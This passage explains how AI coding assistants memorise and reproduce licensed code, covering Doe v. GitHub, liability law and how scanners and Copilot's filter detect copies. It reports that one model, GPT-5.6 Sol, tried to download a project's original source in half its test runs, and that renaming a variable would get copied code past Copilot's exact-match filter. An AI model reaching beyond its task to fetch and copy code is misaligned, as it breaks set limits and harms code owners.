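| Kimi K3 | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 0 | 0 |

The six models left out of the table never exceeded 50% either. Twelve tokens is only about a line of code, so some overlap is bound to be coincidental. But GPT-5.6 Sol was given the same descriptions and never exceeded 14%, so coincidence cannot explain overlaps of three-quarters or more.

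The percentages measure how much of the generated program overlaps with the original. The models usually wrote much shorter programs than the originals, so an overlap of 98% can mean that a model reproduced a modest part of a project and added almost nothing of its own. Copying only a modest part would not help the user much under American law, since taking the important parts of a work can infringe even if most of it is left out.

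GPT-5.6 Sol's results could also help a copyright owner. It built 61% of the programs successfully, nearly as many as Claude Opus 5 (68%), while sharing very little text with the originals. Under the *Altai* test, a defendant would have to argue that the task or efficiency dictated the copied lines, and an owner could cite this result as evidence against that. Copying also did not help the models much. Claude Fable 5 succeeded about equally often whether or not its program overlapped heavily with the original.

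Results for smaller edits are similar. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a test in which models saw the first 40% of a block of changed lines from a real project and tried to finish it. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.1% of the blocks nearly word for word, and 14.5% of a comparison set of blocks from the same projects that programmers had written before its training ended. By contrast, *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared successful solutions to restructuring tasks with the original programmers' changes and found no sign of recitation. One of the models it tested was Claude Opus 4.6, which also copied little in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. The amount of recitation apparently varies a great deal between developers, and even between versions from the same developer.

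Nobody has shown a model reciting a program of several hundred thousand lines from memory. Nine-tenths of the projects in *E2E-SWE* had fewer than about 25,000 lines. Unlike a book, which has a single order from the first page to the last, a large program is spread over thousands of files, and a model would have to recall their names and how they fit together. However, recitation is a practical risk for a popular open-source program of a few thousand lines. A user could describe such a program in ordinary words and get back a close copy of a GPL project, with no reason to suspect that an original existed.

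### Private code and secret training sets

Almost all of these experiments used public code. According to Catal and colleagues, private projects account for more than 80% of contributions on GitHub, but the developers of most coding models leave them out of training. A model cannot memorise code it has never trained on, so if an assistant writes out a distinctive passage from a private program, the code probably reached it another way, for instance through a leak or the user's own project.

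Code that a model saw only once or twice falls in between. All the studies that examined frequency found that models are more likely to memorise code that has more copies. A rare function is therefore much safer than the *Quake* function, but a model can still memorise it. Meeus and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly train on their users' coding sessions, which can include private code. If private files leak and people post them in hundreds of places, a model may learn them as thoroughly as any popular library, although the owner has given nobody permission to use them.

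A code owner usually cannot search the training data of the leading assistants, because the developers keep it secret. The training data of open models such as OLMo 3 can be searched directly, but these models are smaller and weaker than the assistants that companies pay for, so the 3.4% rate for OLMo 3 may not apply to Claude or GPT. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise from 0.1% to 10% of their training data, each an average for particular models, data and methods.

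Researchers can get around some of the secrecy by comparing code written before and after a model's training ended. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found that several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, do not state when their models' training ended. Other developers have trained on data from as late as June 2026, which leaves only a few months of newer code to compare.

Laboratory tests also leave out features of finished products that affect how often they copy code. A company may filter the output, which lowers the rate, and may also give the assistant internet access, which can raise it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download the original source of the project it was working on in half of its runs, while the other assistants tried in at most 3.5% of theirs. Every attempt failed because the researchers had cut the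 network connection. In ordinary use some of those downloads would succeed, and the assistant could then copy public code that its model had never memorised.

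## Doe v. GitHub: the lawsuit over Copilot's output

In November 2022, a few weeks after Tim Davis complained about Copilot, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in the federal trial court for Northern California. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, and objected that Copilot and Codex, the OpenAI tool behind it, gave such code to other people without the authors' names or licence terms. Matthew Butterick, the programmer who had written the polemic against Copilot, was one of their lawyers. Unlike the authors who sued Anthropic and Meta, some of these programmers could show copied output, but they never asked the court to rule that the output infringed their copyright.

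### What the programmers claimed

The first complaint took its examples from two textbooks. Given the opening line of a function called `isEven`, Codex wrote out code from Marijn Haverbeke's *Eloquent JavaScript*. The function tests whether a number is even by subtracting two until it reaches zero or one, a slow method that makes a good exercise. The output also kept the comment `// → ??`, which the book leaves for the reader to work out. The odd method and leftover comment are strong evidence of copying. The other example was weaker, because the complaint called Copilot's test for prime numbers only "substantially similar" to one in *Think JavaScript*. In a motion that HackerNoon reposted, the defence argued that this admission defeated the claim.

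The textbook code did not belong to the programmers who sued. In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar ruled that they could not seek damages because they had not shown that Copilot ever reproduced their own code. They then added examples from three of the five plaintiffs and described the copies as "essentially verbatim". In January 2024 Tigar held that those three could seek damages but the other two could seek only an order against future copying, according to a summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

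Most of the other claims failed early. *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, a page from Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, lists the claims that Tigar dismissed in May 2023.

| Claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Removal of copyright notices, section 1202(b)(1) and (3) | Tigar dismissed it in January and June 2024, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in September 2026 |
| False copyright notices, section 1202(a) | Tigar dismissed it in May 2023 |
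| Fraud and false designation of origin | Tigar dismissed them in May 2023 |
| Unjust enrichment, unfair competition, negligence and interference with business prospects | Tigar dismissed them in January 2024, because federal copyright law displaces them |
| Breach of open-source licences | Pending |
| Breach of GitHub's promise not to sell users' code | Pending |

By the time of the appeal, three claims remained, one under section 1202 and two for breach of contract. None was for copyright infringement, so no judge in the case has had to decide whether a Copilot suggestion infringes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group that supported the defendants, called this omission notable.

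Open-source licences generally let people use the code however they like, so the programmers could not easily claim that training infringed their copyright, as the law firm Skadden (2023) explains. That does not explain why they made no infringement claim over the output, since a copy without the notice breaks the licence's conditions, but their reasons were probably practical. The owner of an American work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few open-source programmers do. The programmers would also have had to prove, function by function, that Copilot took protected expression, and then answer a fair use defence. Section 1202 does not require registration, and a court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. According to the complaint, one unlawful suggestion to each of Copilot's 1.2 million users would cost the defendants at least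 $9 billion, counting three violations per suggestion.

### Must the copy be identical?

Section 1202 is part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to deal with copying on digital networks. It protects copyright management information, such as the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. Section 1202(b) forbids people to intentionally remove or alter this information without permission, or to distribute copies of a work knowing that someone has removed the information. Either act breaks the law only if the person also knows, or has reason to know, that it will help or hide an infringement, according to lecture slides by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026).

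Section 1202(b) is much narrower than ordinary infringement because it requires knowledge. A user who ships a function that the assistant memorised, without suspecting that someone else wrote it, can still infringe copyright, as George Harrison did unknowingly, but does not violate section 1202(b).

The simplest violation of section 1202(b) is to download a photograph, crop out the photographer's name and post the rest. Copilot's output is harder to classify because it often differs from the original code. The programmers stated in their complaint that Copilot often produced verbatim copies but that "even more often it is a modification". Some courts had held that the section covers only identical copies. In *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone* (2020), a jeweller complained that a rival had sold rings like its own without its engraved name. A California judge dismissed the claim because the rival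 had not made identical rings and then removed the engraving. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas refused to require identical copies because the statute does not mention them.

Tigar followed the stricter view in January 2024 and dismissed the claim, but let the programmers try again. In June he dismissed it again because they had not plausibly alleged identical copies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). The programmers had cited a study of memorisation, but Tigar pointed out that it had found Copilot rarely recited code unless the prompt was itself a long excerpt. The programmers' lawyers at the Joseph Saveri Law Firm (2024) then argued that an appeals court needed to resolve the conflict between courts. Tigar agreed on 27 September and allowed an immediate appeal. Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate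 Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called the question one of the first AI issues that a trial court had sent for immediate appeal.

On appeal, the programmers argued that neither the wording nor the purpose of section 1202(b) requires an identical copy. Otherwise, they said, a pirate could avoid liability by deleting the author's name and renaming one variable. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* lists briefs supporting them from the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and a scientific publishers' association. These groups had a direct interest because news publishers were bringing their own section 1202 claims against AI companies.

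The digital rights groups EFF and Public Knowledge (2025) filed a joint brief for the defendants, arguing that Congress had banned removing notices from existing works but had not created a general right to be credited in new ones. Two technology trade associations made a similar argument in Chamber of Progress and CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). They warned that if every output resembling existing code could lead to a claim, the amounts at stake would discourage people from building or using AI tools, and ordinary people who adapt digital material could face claims too. Authors Alliance (2025), which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, also supported the defendants, so two authors' organisations took opposite sides. It proposed that section 1202(b) should cover exact copies and large excerpts but not new adaptations, a test that might still have covered the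 `isEven` output.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision

Two Ninth Circuit judges and a visiting trial judge heard the appeal in February 2026. *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies* (Amy Miller and Nick Robertson, 2026) described them as sceptical of the programmers. The panel ruled on 16 September in an opinion by Judge Eric Miller (*Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, 2026).

The judges first considered standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to have suffered a real injury or face a real risk of one. GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI argued that the mere possibility of Copilot giving out similar code was not enough, but the judges found that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk. The programmers had included examples of their own code in their complaint and alleged that identical copies become more likely as the model grows. This part of the ruling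 helps programmers sue before someone else ships their code. In 2024 a New York judge had dismissed a comparable suit by the news site Raw Story because the site could not show any concrete harm.

The programmers then lost on the meaning of "remove or alter". Miller read the statute as requiring a defendant to take the information off a copy of an existing protected work. According to the programmers' complaint, Copilot learns statistical patterns from billions of lines of code and uses them to predict the most likely continuation of a prompt. In Miller's view, Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices, so it had nothing to remove.

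The programmers also had a theory that the defendants violated section 1202(b) when they copied the programmers' files for training and stripped out the notices. The judges called this the "input" theory and refused to consider it because the programmers had forfeited it by not raising it properly. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. Another plaintiff can still raise the theory, which fits Miller's reading of the statute better because files with notices certainly existed at the training stage.

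Tigar had asked the Ninth Circuit whether section 1202(b) covers only identical copies, but Miller's rule depends on removal and sets no required degree of similarity. In a passage that CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes, the opinion rejects claims about a similar work that lacks the notice "without facts showing its removal or alteration". CCIA adds that the court said similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. Someone who deletes a name from copied code and renames a variable could therefore still be liable. This removes the best argument against requiring identical copies, but leaves open whether the law requires them. Courts may still have to decide how much a copy can change before section 1202(b) stops applying to it.

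### What if the output is word for word?

Miller's reasoning would probably defeat a section 1202(b) claim even if Copilot reproduced Davis's entire sparse matrix function, comments included, without the LGPL notice, since the programmers had already alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies.

It is hard to see that output as a new work. Copyright law treats a word-for-word reproduction as a copy however it was made, and George Harrison was held liable for a tune he had unconsciously copied from memory. The opinion makes more sense if "new" means only that Copilot generated the text afresh instead of editing the original. Even then, the difference is slight. Copying a file and deleting the notice at the top produces the same file as copying everything below the notice, and the author loses credit either way.

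The best defence of the ruling is that Congress used the word "remove". Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision for EFF because it stopped plaintiffs from stretching section 1202 into a new source of liability. Programmers whose code is reproduced word for word can also sue for infringement, which does not depend on how the notice went missing. That would have been the natural claim for the plaintiffs' strongest examples. But it may not be much of a substitute for a programmer who has not registered the code or whose complaint concerns only a short function.

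A later plaintiff might do better by arguing that the model itself contains copies of code. The Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the song lyrics. If an American court accepted that a coding model contains a copy of a file, including the notice, the owner could argue that the output takes the function from that copy and omits the notice. The owner would still need evidence that the company intended this. In 2023 Tigar let the section 1202(b) claim go ahead for a time because the programmers alleged that the defendants had designed Copilot to leave notices out.

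Newer coding assistants may make it easier to prove that a copyright notice was removed. If an assistant downloads a public source file and writes its contents into the user's project without the header, it started from a copy that had the notice and left the notice out. The tool's log might record both steps. The court did not have to consider this, because the complaint was about Copilot completing code from its training.

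Section 1202(a), which forbids providing false copyright information, is the relevant rule when an assistant attaches the wrong licence, as Copilot did to the *Quake* function. It applies only to someone who knows the information is false and intends to help or hide an infringement, so a model's mistake alone is unlikely to violate the rule.

The decision binds federal trial courts in California and the other western states of the Ninth Circuit. Anthropic cited it one day later in music publishers' lawsuit over song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). But the publishers also allege that Anthropic prepared its training data with software that extracts the main text of a web page and drops the footer, where the copyright notice often appears. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* forfeited this input theory, so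 the ruling may help Anthropic less than it hopes.

Courts elsewhere need not follow the ruling. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein had allowed the publisher Ziff Davis to pursue a claim that OpenAI intentionally removed its copyright information, as the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) reported. Stein had not decided whether the claim should succeed.

### Open-source licences as contracts

The programmers' contract claims were not part of the appeal and remain with Judge Tigar. There have been no reports that the programmers asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. If they did not, they normally have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear it.

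American courts have enforced open-source licences under both copyright and contract law. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied open-source software for model railways without naming its authors. The Federal Circuit held that crediting the authors was a condition of the permission to copy, so copying without credit could be copyright infringement. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), Hancom, a Korean company, had used the document-processing program Ghostscript without following its licence, the GPL. A California judge let the owner sue for breach of contract as well as copyright infringement, because Hancom had used the program under publicly available terms.

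Programmers such as the GitHub plaintiffs can sue for breach of contract without registering their code or showing that anyone removed a notice. The licence requires people to include the notice, so omitting it can break the contract. EFF and CCIA said section 1202 does not impose that requirement.

But the contract claims may bring back the question the programmers avoided. The MIT licence requires its notice in all copies or "substantial portions" of the software, so a court would have to decide whether a suggested function is a substantial portion of the original. That could be difficult for a short function from a large library. The defendants can also argue that they never accepted the licence. GitHub's terms of service already let it host and analyse what users upload, so it may not have needed the open-source licences for training. This argument is less useful to OpenAI, which doesn't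 host the plaintiffs' code.

Proving damages is a further difficulty, because contract damages compensate for actual losses and an author who gives code away has trouble showing any. Artifex could point to the fee it charges companies that prefer not to follow the GPL, but most programmers on GitHub do not sell a paid version. An order requiring Copilot to supply attribution may therefore be worth more to them than damages.

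The remaining contract claim concerns GitHub's terms of service, which state that users do not give GitHub the right to sell their content. The programmers argue that GitHub broke these terms by charging for Copilot. GitHub can answer that it sells a tool and not the code, which is convincing for ordinary suggestions but less so for word-for-word copies. A ruling on this point would matter little to other AI companies because it depends on GitHub's own terms.

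### Who is responsible for an infringing suggestion

The programmers sued only the companies that made and sold the tool. Someone who later sues for infringement over a coding assistant's output could also sue the developer who accepted the code and the developer's employer.

The developer and the employer are the simplest cases, because both make copies of their own. The employer is also liable for copying by its staff, as Altai was for Arney's. Copyright owners would usually sue the employer because it has more money and controls the product. Some vendors promise to cover their customers' legal costs, but this does not change who infringed.

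The provider's liability depends on who makes the copy that appears on the user's screen. American courts generally hold a company directly liable only if it did the copying itself, not merely because someone used its machine. In the *Cablevision* case (2008), a cable company let customers record television programmes on its servers. The Second Circuit held that the customers made the recordings, because they chose the programme and pressed the button. Anthropic makes a similar argument in the music case, contending that any copied lyrics result from users' conduct, not its own.

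This argument is strong if a user pastes in a competitor's source file and asks for a translation, but much weaker for memorised code. A Cablevision customer asked for a particular programme, whereas Davis asked for a sparse matrix transpose and Copilot determined the text. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for similar reasons, and an American court could do the same without departing from *Cablevision*. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a computer-access claim against Perplexity, the maker of an AI shopping agent, because Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's systems (McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The ruling did not concern copyright, but AI companies will probably cite it to argue that an agent's actions belong to the user.

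If the user made the copy, a copyright owner can still try to hold the provider responsible for the user's infringement. The Supreme Court made this much harder in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox thousands of notices about customers who shared pirated music, and Cox had kept many of them connected. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion in 2019. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is responsible only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. An owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) notes that GitHub, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had joined a brief arguing for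 this standard.

Before *Cox*, if Davis had told GitHub that Copilot was giving his function to users and GitHub had done nothing, he could have argued that its knowledge made it liable for what those users did with the code. After *Cox*, he would need evidence that GitHub intended the infringement. Intent would be very difficult to prove because a general coding assistant has so many lawful uses. It would be easier to prove against a company that advertised a tool for disguising other people's code.

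*Cox* does not protect a provider that makes the copy itself, so memorised output is still a risk. The Supreme Court also did not rule on vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement that it could have stopped. The Fourth Circuit had already rejected that claim against Cox because customers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music. A provider that charges a flat subscription for its coding assistant could make the same argument. The provider can control its assistant's output much more closely than Cox could control its customers' downloads, but a copyright owner would still have to show that customers pay for the copied code.

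## How scanning tools detect copied code

A company that sells a program containing copied code can be liable even if nobody there knew about the copying, so it has good reason to look for copies before release. Tools for this existed long before AI assistants, because programmers have always pasted in code from other projects. The tools compare different things, and a copy that one of them finds at once can escape another completely. Suppose that the `sort_scores` function from the *Altai* example belongs to an open-source project, which publishes it with a notice at the top:

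```python
# Copyright 2019 The Cardfile Authors
# SPDX-License-Identifier: GPL-3.0-only
def sort_scores(scores):
    # pick up one card at a time, like a bridge hand
    for i in range(1, len(scores)):
        card = scores[i]
        gap = i
        while gap > 0 and scores[gap - 1] > card:
            scores[gap] = scores[gap - 1]
            gap = gap - 1
        scores[gap] = card
    return scores
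```

The second line is a standard tag that names the licence. A programmer at another company asks an assistant for a sorting function, and the assistant reproduces this one from its training data but omits the first two lines.

### Notices and dependency lists

Many compliance tools look for licences rather than copied code. ScanCode, a free tool, compares each file's text with a large index of licence texts and shorter notices, and identifies the copyright owner using a grammar of common copyright statements. In the original file, it would report the Cardfile Authors on line 1 and the GPL on line 2. In ScanCode's *Basic Options*, a sample record for the line "License: Apache-2.0" includes the line number, the matching rule and a score of 100.

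The wording of licence notices varies widely. The Linux kernel's source files once stated that a file was under the GPL in about 800 different ways, according to Ombredanne (2020) in *Free and Open Source Software License Compliance*. Some scanners therefore search for typical phrases, while others measure how close a text is to each known licence. FOSSology, a Linux Foundation project, has a scanner for each method.

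Scanners also read dependency lists. Most modern programs rely on libraries that the build process downloads. Programmers name the libraries they want in a manifest file, and a lockfile records the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries need. A scanner can look up each library's licence, but the records are often poor. Ombredanne reports a study of 4,892 popular packages, in which roughly 75% declared a licence for the whole package and fewer than 15% had notices in individual files that agreed with it.

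Neither method would find the copied sorting function. Its notice is gone, and the company never installed the Cardfile project, so no dependency list mentions it. If the assistant had generated an MIT notice, ScanCode would report the MIT license. Programmers who paste code by hand sometimes add a comment linking to the source, which a scanner can detect, but programmers who accept an assistant's suggestion have no link to add.

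### Winnowing

To find the function itself, a tool has to compare it with other people's code. According to Ombredanne, the Software Heritage archive alone held more than 8 billion different source files by 2020, too many to compare one by one with every file in a company's codebase. Scanners instead store a fingerprint of each file, a small set of numbers computed from its contents, and look for numbers that two files share.

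A standard way of choosing those numbers comes from Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, a 2003 paper. Aiken runs MOSS, a service that universities use to find copied programming assignments. The algorithm begins by normalising the code, which means removing spaces and comments and replacing every variable name with the same letter, here `V`. It then computes a hash for every run of `k` tokens. A hash is a number that is always the same for the same text and almost always different for different texts. Finally, the algorithm slides a window across the hashes, `w` at a time, and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. In Python:

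```python
import zlib

def winnow(tokens, k=5, w=4):
    hashes = [zlib.crc32(" ".join(tokens[i:i + k]).encode())
              for i in range(len(tokens) - k + 1)]
    kept = set()
    for start in range(len(hashes) - w + 1):
        window = range(start, start + w)
        best = min(window, key=lambda i: (hashes[i], -i))
        kept.add((hashes[best], best))      # the hash and its position
    return kept
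```

The values 5 and 4 are the defaults in *Fingerprinting & similarity*, part of the documentation for PyReprism, a Python library for finding copied code. After normalising, the `while` line of the sorting function has 14 tokens: `while V > 0 and V [ V - 1 ] > V :`. They form ten overlapping runs of five. The two-digit hashes below are invented for readability.

| Position | Run of five tokens | Hash |
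|---|---|---|
| 1 | `while V > 0 and` | 62 |
| 2 | `V > 0 and V` | 35 |
| 3 | `> 0 and V [` | 81 |
| 4 | `0 and V [ V` | 47 |
| 5 | `and V [ V -` | 58 |
| 6 | `V [ V - 1` | 24 |
| 7 | `[ V - 1 ]` | 90 |
| 8 | `V - 1 ] >` | 73 |
| 9 | `- 1 ] > V` | 51 |
| 10 | `1 ] > V :` | 39 |

The first window holds 62, 35, 81 and 47, so the algorithm keeps the smallest, 35. The second window drops 62 and adds 58, and 35 is still the smallest. In each of the next four windows the smallest is 24. The last window holds 90, 73, 51 and 39, so the algorithm keeps 39. The fingerprint of the line is therefore 35, 24 and 39, three of the ten numbers.

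Any eight consecutive tokens that two files share will produce a match. They contain four runs of five tokens, which fill exactly one window. The algorithm chooses a hash based only on the window's contents, so it keeps the same hash in both files. In general, any shared passage of at least `w + k - 1` tokens is guaranteed to produce a match. Shared passages of five to seven tokens may produce one, depending on the surrounding code, and shorter passages never do.

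A larger window makes the index smaller. Two neighbouring windows together cover `w + 1` hashes, and moving from one to the next adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of those hashes is at either end. On random data, the probability of this is 2/(`w` + 1), or 40% for a window of four. Schleimer and his colleagues tested a window of 100 on half a million web pages, hashing runs of 50 characters, and kept about 2% of the hashes, as the formula predicts. An older method, which keeps every hash divisible by 50, kept about as many hashes but left one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters with no fingerprint, so a copy of that stretch would have gone unnoticed.

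Changes to the copied line affect the fingerprint very differently:

| Change to the `while` line | Tokens after normalising | Original fingerprints that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `gap`, `scores` and `card` | no change | 35, 24, 39 |
| Swap the two conditions | `while V [ V - 1 ] > V and V > 0 :` | 24 |
| Translate it into C | `while ( V > 0 && V [ V - 1 ] > V ) {` | 24 |
| Replace the loop with a call to Python's own `sort` | `V . V ( )` | none |

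The normalising step prevents renamed variables from affecting the match. Without it, renaming the three variables would change every hash, because each of the ten runs contains at least one name. Moving the whole function elsewhere in the file changes only the fingerprints at its edges.

The swapped version and the C version both keep 24 because the eight tokens `V [ V - 1 ] > V` are unchanged. This is weak evidence of copying, because the same eight tokens occur wherever a program compares neighbouring items in a list. In C, the line that starts the outer loop would normally become `for (int i = 1; i < n; i++) {`, which shares no run of five tokens with the Python. A real scanner uses longer runs to avoid trivial matches, but the longer the runs, the less of a translation it finds.

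### Commercial scanners and their false matches

SCANOSS, a company whose scanning engine is open source, says it uses winnowing with 32-bit hashes. It sends the hashes to its database, not the customer's code, so the code stays private. The database covers more than 100 million open-source files, according to *SCANOSS*, a guide from the open-source compliance project OpenChain. Two competitors describe similar methods without naming the algorithm. Black Duck's *About snippet matching* describes using a sliding window to create hashes, which the company calls codeprints. FossID uses one-way hashes and claims in *Effective Methods of OSS Snippet Detection* (2025) that they tolerate renaming and minor logic changes.

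The vendors also publish rough thresholds. Black Duck can match as few as five to seven lines of average code. One line can be enough if it is dense, while very short lines may require more than 20. It reads only the first megabyte of each file unless an administrator raises the limit. FossID can match six lines but recommends that customers investigate matches of ten or more. It warns that with a threshold of 20, a program could contain hundreds of lines from one project in short pieces without any being reported. `rangeCheck`, the function for which Google was liable to Oracle, had nine lines, so it would have fallen below FossID's recommended threshold.

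Lower thresholds produce more false matches. AboutCode's *Importance of snippet matching for software provenance analysis* draws on hundreds of software audits by nexB, the company that develops ScanCode. In audits where nexB also used a leading commercial snippet scanner, false matches outnumbered true ones by ten to one or more. Two programs may share code because the same tool generated it, there is only one way to call an interface, or both contain the same standard list of imports. Popular open-source files also appear in thousands of projects, so a true match can come with a long list of possible owners. nexB has an interest in the result, since ScanCode is an alternative to the tools it criticises, but Black Duck also requires a person to review each snippet match before adding it to a product's component inventory.

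The scanners use rules of thumb to choose between possible owners. SCANOSS normally selects the oldest component that contains the file, while Black Duck starts with the highest-ranked component in its database and then considers licence risk before age. Either tool could name a project that had itself copied the function.

Output from an assistant is harder to match than pasted code, because a model may change something each time it writes a function. AboutCode, the organisation that now maintains ScanCode, has developed a fingerprint that tolerates more changes. AboutCode's *Content Chunking and Fingerprint design for Approximate search* describes how it combines the hashes of a whole fragment into one. Written as ones and zeros, three short hashes might be 1011, 1001 and 0011. The combined fingerprint takes the more common digit in each column, which gives 1011. If an edit changes the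 third hash to 0111, the result is still 1011. Larger edits change a few digits, so the tool counts two fragments as similar if few of their digits differ.

To test approximate code search, AboutCode indexed the 50,000 JavaScript packages that other packages depend on most, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write code similar to each of 100 named packages. AboutCode's *Testing for live approximate search of GenAI code* reports matches for 30 of the 100 files. Because each prompt named the package to imitate, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary requests lead to copying. Some matches were false, including one on a standard list of colour codes for text terminals that many packages contain.

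### Comparing structure

Researchers sort copies, which they call clones, into four types:

| Type | What may differ from the original | Example with `sort_scores` | Method that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | the bridge-hand comment is missing | nearly any text comparison |
| 2 | Also names, constants and data types | `card` becomes `item` | fingerprints of normalised tokens |
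| 3 | Also some statements, which the copier adds, removes or changes | an extra line in the loop | fingerprints in part, or a comparison of structure |
| 4 | Everything except the result | a different sorting method | running the code, or learned embeddings |

JPlag, a plagiarism detector from Karlsruhe, targets the middle of this range. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen describe its method, greedy string tiling, in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*. JPlag turns each program into a sequence of tokens that represent its structure, such as the start of a loop or an assignment, and leaves out the names. It then finds the longest run of tokens that two programs share, marks it as a tile, and repeats the search on the unmarked tokens until no shared run reaches a minimum length. The similarity score is twice the number of matched tokens divided by the total number in both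 programs.

In a simplified version with one token per statement or block ending, `sort_scores` has 12 tokens:

```text
function  loop  assign  assign  loop  assign  assign  end-loop
assign  end-loop  return  end-function
```

An exact copy scores 2 × 12 / 24, or 100%, even if every name is different. Suppose the minimum run is five tokens and someone adds a line that does nothing, such as `assert True`, after `gap = i`. The copy now matches in runs of four and eight tokens. Only the longer run counts, so the score falls to 2 × 8 / 25, or 64%. A second useless line, just before the function puts the card in its place, leaves three runs of four tokens, so the score falls to zero even though the function still does the same thing.

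Programs can insert such lines automatically, or language models can rewrite the code. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025) tested two defences on student programs from several university courses, in more than four million comparisons. One removes statements that have no effect and puts reordered statements back into a standard order. The other joins neighbouring matches separated by a small gap.

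Researchers testing the plagiarism detector JPlag measured the gap between how similar copies are to their originals and how similar unrelated programs are to each other. Defences added to JPlag widened the median gap by up to 99.65 percentage points against inserted lines, but by at most 22 points against automatic restructuring and 19 against rewriting by AI. JPlag therefore remains much weaker against AI rewriting than against the older trick of inserting lines. The researchers also advise against using a fixed similarity score as the threshold for plagiarism, because normal similarity varies between assignments.

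Tools can also compare syntax trees, in which a loop is a branch and the statements inside it are smaller branches. An extra line changes only one part of the tree, so this method handles Type 3 clones better. It takes much more computation than looking up a hash, so it is more practical for comparing two suspect programs than for searching billions of files.

Learned embeddings depend least on the code's exact text. A neural network turns each function into a list of numbers, and functions that do similar things get similar lists. JFrog's *Snippet Detection* describes a commercial scanner that likewise fingerprints the meaning of each function, regardless of names and formatting. Such a tool may find a translation that winnowing misses. But it may also match two independently written insertion sorts, which share a method, and copyright doesn't protect methods.

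### Checks inside the assistants

Copilot's filter checks code before it reaches the user's program. In June 2022, GitHub let users block suggestions of 150 characters or more that match public code, ignoring spaces (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). Without its comment and spaces, `sort_scores` has 163 characters, just long enough to be blocked. If the filter requires every character except spaces to match exactly, changing `card` to `item` would get the function past it, because no unchanged stretch would be longer than 50 characters. This may be why Tim Davis received a function so close to his own with the filter on.

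If a user allows matches to public code and accepts a matching suggestion, Copilot records the addresses of the public files and any licences it found, so the user can consult them. According to GitHub, Copilot does not check code that the user wrote or suggestions that the user altered. The coding agent also records matches in its session logs. Some Copilot products have no option to block matches.

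A reference doesn't show which licence applies. In a sample log from GitHub, Copilot's answer to FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in printing numbers and words, matches one file under the GPL and another with no known licence. In a second example, one matching file is under the MIT licence and the other has no known licence. Thousands of people have written solutions to FizzBuzz, and the user probably doesn't need a licence from any of them.

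Amazon's coding assistant CodeWhisperer, later renamed Q Developer, has a reference tracker that flags suggestions resembling open-source code and logs the source and licence. Google's Gemini Code Assist cites the source when a suggestion quotes from one at length, and administrators can block such suggestions.

CodeGenLink, an experimental extension for Copilot, also searches beyond GitHub. It asks a language model with web access for pages related to the generated code, extracts the code from those pages, and shows the user only links whose code is similar enough. It then tries to find the licence. In *CodeGenLink*, Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues (2025) tested the extension on 201 programming tasks in Java and Python and judged by hand whether each link was relevant.

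When a clone detector filtered the links, 88% to 90% of those shown were relevant at the loosest setting and all were relevant at the strictest. Filtering by comparing word counts did worse, with 58% to 81% of links relevant on the first set of 101 tasks. The licences were correct in 103 of 109 cases in the first set and 120 of 131 in the second.

On the second set of 100 tasks, however, only 14 of the 263 links returned by the web search were highly relevant, and they covered 11 of the 100 functions. The researchers could not tell how many of the other 89 had a source that the search missed, because no collection of generated code with known origins exists. They had also chosen the first set from tasks for which an earlier study had found a relevant link. CodeGenLink is good at rejecting irrelevant pages, but a user who gets no link learns very little about where the code came from.

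### Indemnities that depend on the settings

Several vendors promise to cover paying customers' costs if generated code infringes someone's copyright, but often only if the customer checks for copied code. FOSSA, which sells a scanner, notes that Copilot's indemnity requires the customer to use the tool's duplicate detection filter. A company that turned the filter off to get more suggestions could lose the indemnity.

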